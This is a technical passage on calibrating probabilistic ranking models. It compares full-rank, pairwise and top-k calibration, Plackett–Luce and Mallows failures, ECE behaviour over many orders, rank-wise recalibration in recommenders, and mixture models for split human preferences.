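Let Π be the order a person actually gives, h the predicted distribution over all orders, and h[π] the probability of a particular order π under h. In the last two rows of the table, h_sub is the predicted distribution over the relative orders of k chosen items, and h_top is the predicted distribution over the first k places.

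| Kind of calibration | Condition | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | P(Π = π given h = p) = p[π] | comparing whole orders and committing to one |
| Rankwise | P(Π = π given h[π] = α) = α | accepting or rejecting one order fixed in advance |
| Sub-k | P(the k items come in order ρ given h_sub = q) = q[ρ] | choosing between two items (k = 2) |
| Top-k | P(the first k places are ρ given h_top = q) = q[ρ] | choosing the best item (k = 1) |

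Full-rank calibration is tested on cases that share the same complete prediction, while rankwise calibration pools all cases in which one order has the same predicted probability. Two groups can have the same probability for that order but different predictions for the others. If the probability is too high for one group and too low for the other, the errors can cancel out and the order passes the rankwise test, as with the 30% rain forecast that was right only on average.

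Full-rank calibration implies all the other kinds, because the probability of a pair or a first place is a sum over whole orders. Thies and colleagues prove that no other kind implies full-rank calibration, except calibration for every place but the last, since only one item then remains for last place. With three items, top-2 calibration is therefore the same as full-rank calibration. With four or more items, neither sub-2 nor top-2 calibration implies the other.

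Rankwise calibration doesn't guarantee correct probabilities for pairs or first places either. In one of their examples, two situations are equally common and every order passes the rankwise test, but the model gives item 1 a 50% chance of first place in one situation and 17% in the other, when the true chance is 33% in both. For each order, the errors cancel between the two situations. Adding up the predicted chances of the orders that start with item 1 gives a different total in each situation, so a calibration test for first place checks the two situations separately and the errors no longer cancel.

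The way mistakes are scored also affects which probabilities matter. If a developer must publish one order and each pair that a reader would reverse adds a penalty, the expected penalty depends only on the pairwise probabilities. The developer needs the probability of the whole order if only an exact match counts.

### Right pairs, wrong orders

In the following example, all six orders of three items are equally common. Thies and colleagues use one model to show that correct probabilities for pairs don't guarantee correct probabilities for whole orders, and another to show the same for first-place probabilities.

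| Prediction | True | Model with correct pairs | Model with correct first places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 17% | 33% | 33% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 17% | 8% | 0% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 17% | 8% | 33% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 17% | 8% | 0% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 17% | 8% | 33% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 beats 2 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 beats 3 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 beats 3 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Item 1 is first | 33% | 42% | 33% |
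| Item 2 is first | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| Item 3 is first | 33% | 42% | 33% |

The model with correct pairwise probabilities gives the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 twice their true probability. These two orders disagree on every pair, so the excess cancels out in each pairwise probability. A developer who publishes an order only if the model predicts that at least 30% of people hold it would publish 1, 2, 3, although only 17% of people hold it. Recalibrating the pairwise probabilities would not prevent this, because they are already correct.

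A Plackett–Luce model can make the opposite mistake. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rank its answers short, medium, long, and the other half rank them long, medium, short. Users then split 50/50 on every pair, so a Plackett–Luce model that predicts every pair correctly must give all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts a 33% chance that the medium answer is ranked first, though nobody ranks it first, and a 17% chance of each of the six possible rankings, though only two occur.

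Training on whole orders makes the first-place prediction worse. Once first place is filled, the medium answer always takes second, so training raises its score, which also determines its predicted chance of coming first. The penalty is lowest when the medium answer is √2 times as strong as the others. Its predicted chance of being first is then 41%, and its predicted chance of beating either rival rises to 59%.

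Roitman notes that Plackett–Luce training maximises the likelihood of the observed rankings, which is not a calibration objective. Maximising likelihood would also produce calibrated predictions if the model could represent the true distribution, but here it can't. If the short and long answers have strength 1 and the medium answer has strength t, the medium answer beats either rival with probability t / (1 + t) and comes first with probability t / (2 + t). The medium answer should win half of its comparisons with each rival, which requires t = 1, but never come first, which requires t = 0. No Plackett–Luce scores fit both.

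A temperature works only when the model has stretched all the gaps between scores by the same factor. Suppose the correct scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give the most likely order a probability of 49%. A model that doubles the gaps gives that order 76%. Dividing its scores by T = 2 restores the 49%, along with every pairwise and top-1 probability. But if all the scores are equal, as with the three answer lengths, dividing them by any number leaves the probabilities unchanged.

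### Tests on films and political parties

Thies and colleagues tested five methods on two sets of real preferences. In the political data, 170 survey respondents rated German parties on questions such as how conservative each party is, and the models used these answers to predict each person's ranking of six parties. The film data contain 602 people's rankings of 15 films, based on their star ratings. There are fewer possible ratings than films, so each film ranking depends partly on how the researchers broke ties.

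| Method | How it predicts | Calibration on the two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise classifiers | a decision tree for each pair, followed by Platt scaling | best on pairs, but gives no probabilities for longer orders |
| Pairwise classifiers converted to Plackett–Luce | scores fitted to the pairwise probabilities | poor, even on pairs |
| Plackett–Luce | a neural network gives each item a score | generally poor |
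| Mallows | one central order, with other orders less likely the more they differ from it | generally poor |
| Classifier over whole orders | a separate probability for each order in the training data | good in some tests, poor on pairs |

The conversion to Plackett–Luce introduced errors in the pairwise probabilities themselves. Fifteen films form 105 pairs, each with its own predicted probability, but Plackett–Luce has only 14 free score differences. It usually can't reproduce all 105 probabilities, so fitting it undoes part of the Platt scaling. There is a separate problem in the example with three answer lengths, where the conversion reproduces every pair's probability exactly but still gets the whole orders wrong.

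The Mallows model gives an order a probability proportional to exp(−λ × d), where d is the number of pairs it reverses from the central order and λ controls how quickly the probability falls as d grows. With three items and λ = 1, the central order gets 49% and its reverse gets 2%. Thies and colleagues suggest that this model did badly because it uses the same central order and λ for everyone. The more likely problem is that one central order can't describe a population with several common orders. Ignoring individual differences doesn't by itself cause miscalibration, since a model that gave everyone the population's true frequencies would be calibrated.

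The classifier over whole orders avoids this restriction, but it has to learn about each order separately. The film data contain only 260 different orders, and the classifier divides the remaining probability equally among all other orders.

The political results are tentative because each of the five test rounds used only 34 people. If the ECE is calculated separately for each round, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 for predictions near 50%, or more if the predictions fall into several bins. The study also compares the methods by calibration, not by how well they distinguish one person's preferences from another's.

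Thies and colleagues ran further tests on classification datasets, using a simple classifier's probabilities to rank the classes. Most methods were well calibrated when there were few possible orders and worse when there were many. The pairwise classifiers were most often the best. These rankings contain no human disagreement, because the same features always produce the same order, so the tests provide little evidence about predicting split preferences.

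### Why the error shrinks as the orders multiply

A low ECE is weak evidence of calibration when there are many possible orders. To measure rankwise calibration, Thies and colleagues calculate an ECE for each order and average the results. For any one prediction, the gaps between true and predicted probabilities add up to at most 2. Since m items have m! possible orders, the average gap can't exceed 2 / m!.

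Suppose half of a population holds one order, the other half holds the reverse, and a model gives every order the same probability. The prediction misses the pattern completely, but its ECE still falls towards zero as the number of items grows:

| Items | Possible orders | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 |

One remedy, used by Thies and colleagues, is to count only the most frequent orders, which together make up 95% of the observed rankings. In the example with five items, this leaves two orders and raises the ECE from 0.016 to 0.49. It helps much less with the films, where 602 people gave 260 different orders, because most of the orders are rare and the ECE stays close to zero. Selecting orders because they occurred also makes a model appear to underestimate them, since some occurred only by chance.

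They also suggest Jeffreys divergence, which takes the ratio between probabilities into account. An order with observed frequency p and predicted probability q contributes

(p − q) × log(p / q)

If a model predicts 0.1% and the frequency is 1%, the gap is 0.009 and the contribution is 0.021. If it predicts 50% and the frequency is 50.9%, the gap is the same but the contribution is only 0.00016. The measure therefore makes serious errors about rare orders visible. However, it becomes infinite when an order with a positive predicted probability never occurs in a bin, which is common with rare orders. A developer would have to smooth the frequencies first, and the result would depend on the smoothing method.

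Thies and colleagues measure full-rank calibration with a kernel estimator. For each person in the test data, it averages the actual orders of other people with similar predicted distributions, weighting the most similar people most heavily. It then takes the squared distance between this average and the prediction. In the example with five items, the result would be about 0.49, so the estimator would detect the failure. The estimator avoids bins, but it needs enough people with similar predictions. With 170 respondents and 720 possible orders, it must either use very few neighbours or average over people whose predictions differ.

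The most practical suggestion is to test pairs first, then triples, then longer orders, because each pair has far more data than each complete order. A pairwise ECE above about 0.1 is enough to rule out full-rank calibration, provided the test set is large enough to keep chance variation well below 0.1. A model that fails on pairs could still pass the rankwise test, since rankwise calibration doesn't imply correct pairwise probabilities.

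A model that passes tests on pairs and triples can still be wrong about whole rankings. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers. Half of the people rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. A model instead predicts that half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. It has the right probabilities for every pair and triple, for the first place and for the first two places, but it assigns zero probability to both of the rankings that people hold.

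### Correcting the top of the list

Because full-rank calibration is so hard to achieve and test, a developer can calibrate only the probability that a decision requires. To decide whether to publish a system's proposed order, the developer can treat agreement with the whole order as one yes-or-no event, record how often people agree, and fit an ordinary recalibration curve to those cases. Choosing the best answer requires correcting the top-1 probabilities separately.

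Probabilities that are corrected separately can contradict each other. No distribution over rankings can give an answer a 60% chance of being first and only a 55% chance of beating one of its rivals, because the answer must beat every rival to be first. A developer who needs both probabilities has to reconcile them.

Recalibrating the top-1 probabilities also doesn't always work. In the example with three answer lengths, the Plackett–Luce model predicts a 33% chance of first place for each answer, while the true chances are 50%, 0% and 50%. The true chances also average 33%, so the pooled top-1 ECE is zero and a recalibration curve leaves the predictions unchanged. A model that ranks fixed items, such as parties, could learn a separate correction for each item. Chatbot answers are new for every prompt, so the correction would have to depend on something else, such as their length.

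*Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations* (Sato, 2024) shows how rank information can help. Recommender systems usually show a user only the highest-ranked items, but developers fit recalibration curves to all items. With one recommendation model and Gaussian calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.001 over all items and 0.070 over the top 20. Most items had predictions below 10%, so they dominated the overall average. At mid-range probabilities, the errors for top items and other items also had opposite signs and cancelled out.

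Predictions for best-of-n winners were similarly miscalibrated, but they were mostly too high. Sato found both overestimates and underestimates among the top items, depending on their rank. An existing method that only lowers predictions therefore made calibration worse in almost every test.

His own method first ranks the items and takes each user's top 20. It then fits a separate curve to each group of five ranks and gives higher-ranked items more weight. The tests used KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users had seen all 3,327 videos, so missing data did not distort the results. The table shows the ECE over the top 20, averaged across ten random splits of the data.

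| Recommendation model | No correction | Platt scaling, all items | Platt scaling, by rank | Isotonic regression, all items | Isotonic regression, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 0.340 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.012 |
| LightGCN | 0.554 | 0.132 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| BPR | 0.446 | 0.143 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.011 |

Fitting by rank reduced the error in every case. When a model predicted film ratings from one to five stars, fitting isotonic regression to all items raised the error in the top 20 from 0.075 to 0.177 stars, while fitting by rank lowered it to 0.026. Using about five groups of ranks worked best, because a single curve ignores the differences between ranks and a separate curve for each rank has too little data.

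Sato selects and orders the items before correcting their probabilities, so the recommendations stay the same. But the curves for different groups can give the sixth item a higher probability than the fifth, which would matter to a shop that multiplies each purchase probability by the item's profit.

These are probabilities that a user will like an item, not that the user will rank items in a particular order. If a user has a 60% chance of liking each of two videos, we can't tell from those figures which one the user would prefer. The same idea could work for the probability that an item ranks first or that a complete order is correct, with human rankings as labels, but Sato did not test either.

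*EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also attaches a confidence to each position, in recommendation lists written by a language model. It calculates the confidence from three signals inside the model, including how concentrated its attention is, and uses it to reorder the list. The paper states that this confidence is not a calibrated probability in the usual sense. A training penalty pushes it towards a fixed value for the position where the correct item appears (1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.50 for third). A model could minimise this penalty by always giving each position its fixed value, even if the rankings were random, so the confidence can't replace a measured frequency.

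### Mixtures of rankings

Like an ensemble of reward functions, a mixture of Plackett–Luce models can represent a population whose groups rank answers differently. Each group has its own scores, and the predicted probability of an order is the average over the groups, weighted by their shares of the population. With two equal groups and wide score gaps, a mixture can match the example with three answer lengths almost exactly. It gives the medium answer close to a 0% chance of being first and still predicts 50% for every pair.

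The groups are hard to learn. *MoPLEx* adapts an earlier proof that rankings of m answers can't always identify a mixture of k groups if m is 2k − 1 or less. Pairwise votes are therefore not enough even for two groups, which need rankings of at least four answers, while four groups need at least eight.

People rarely rank that many chatbot answers, so *MoPLEx* adds answers generated by a language model and places them below the ones people ranked. In a check with trained ranking models, more than 81% of the added answers scored below the existing ones, but the rest may have been misplaced. The added answers make the groups identifiable only under the method's assumptions, and they provide no new evidence about human preferences.

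The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, treating its four rating criteria (helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness) as the groups. The mixture ordered 75.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.5% for a single Plackett–Luce model with the same added answers. The method assigns each ranking to the group that best fits it. If the researchers did this with the test rankings too, the comparison may favour the mixture, because each ranking was matched to the best of four groups.

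The reported result measures accuracy rather than calibration, so it doesn't show whether the predicted shares match the real ones. To test that, a developer would need held-out rankings from people whose groups the model doesn't know in advance. The developer could also use those rankings to adjust the groups' weights and temperatures, but only if the rankings are long enough to distinguish one mixture from another.
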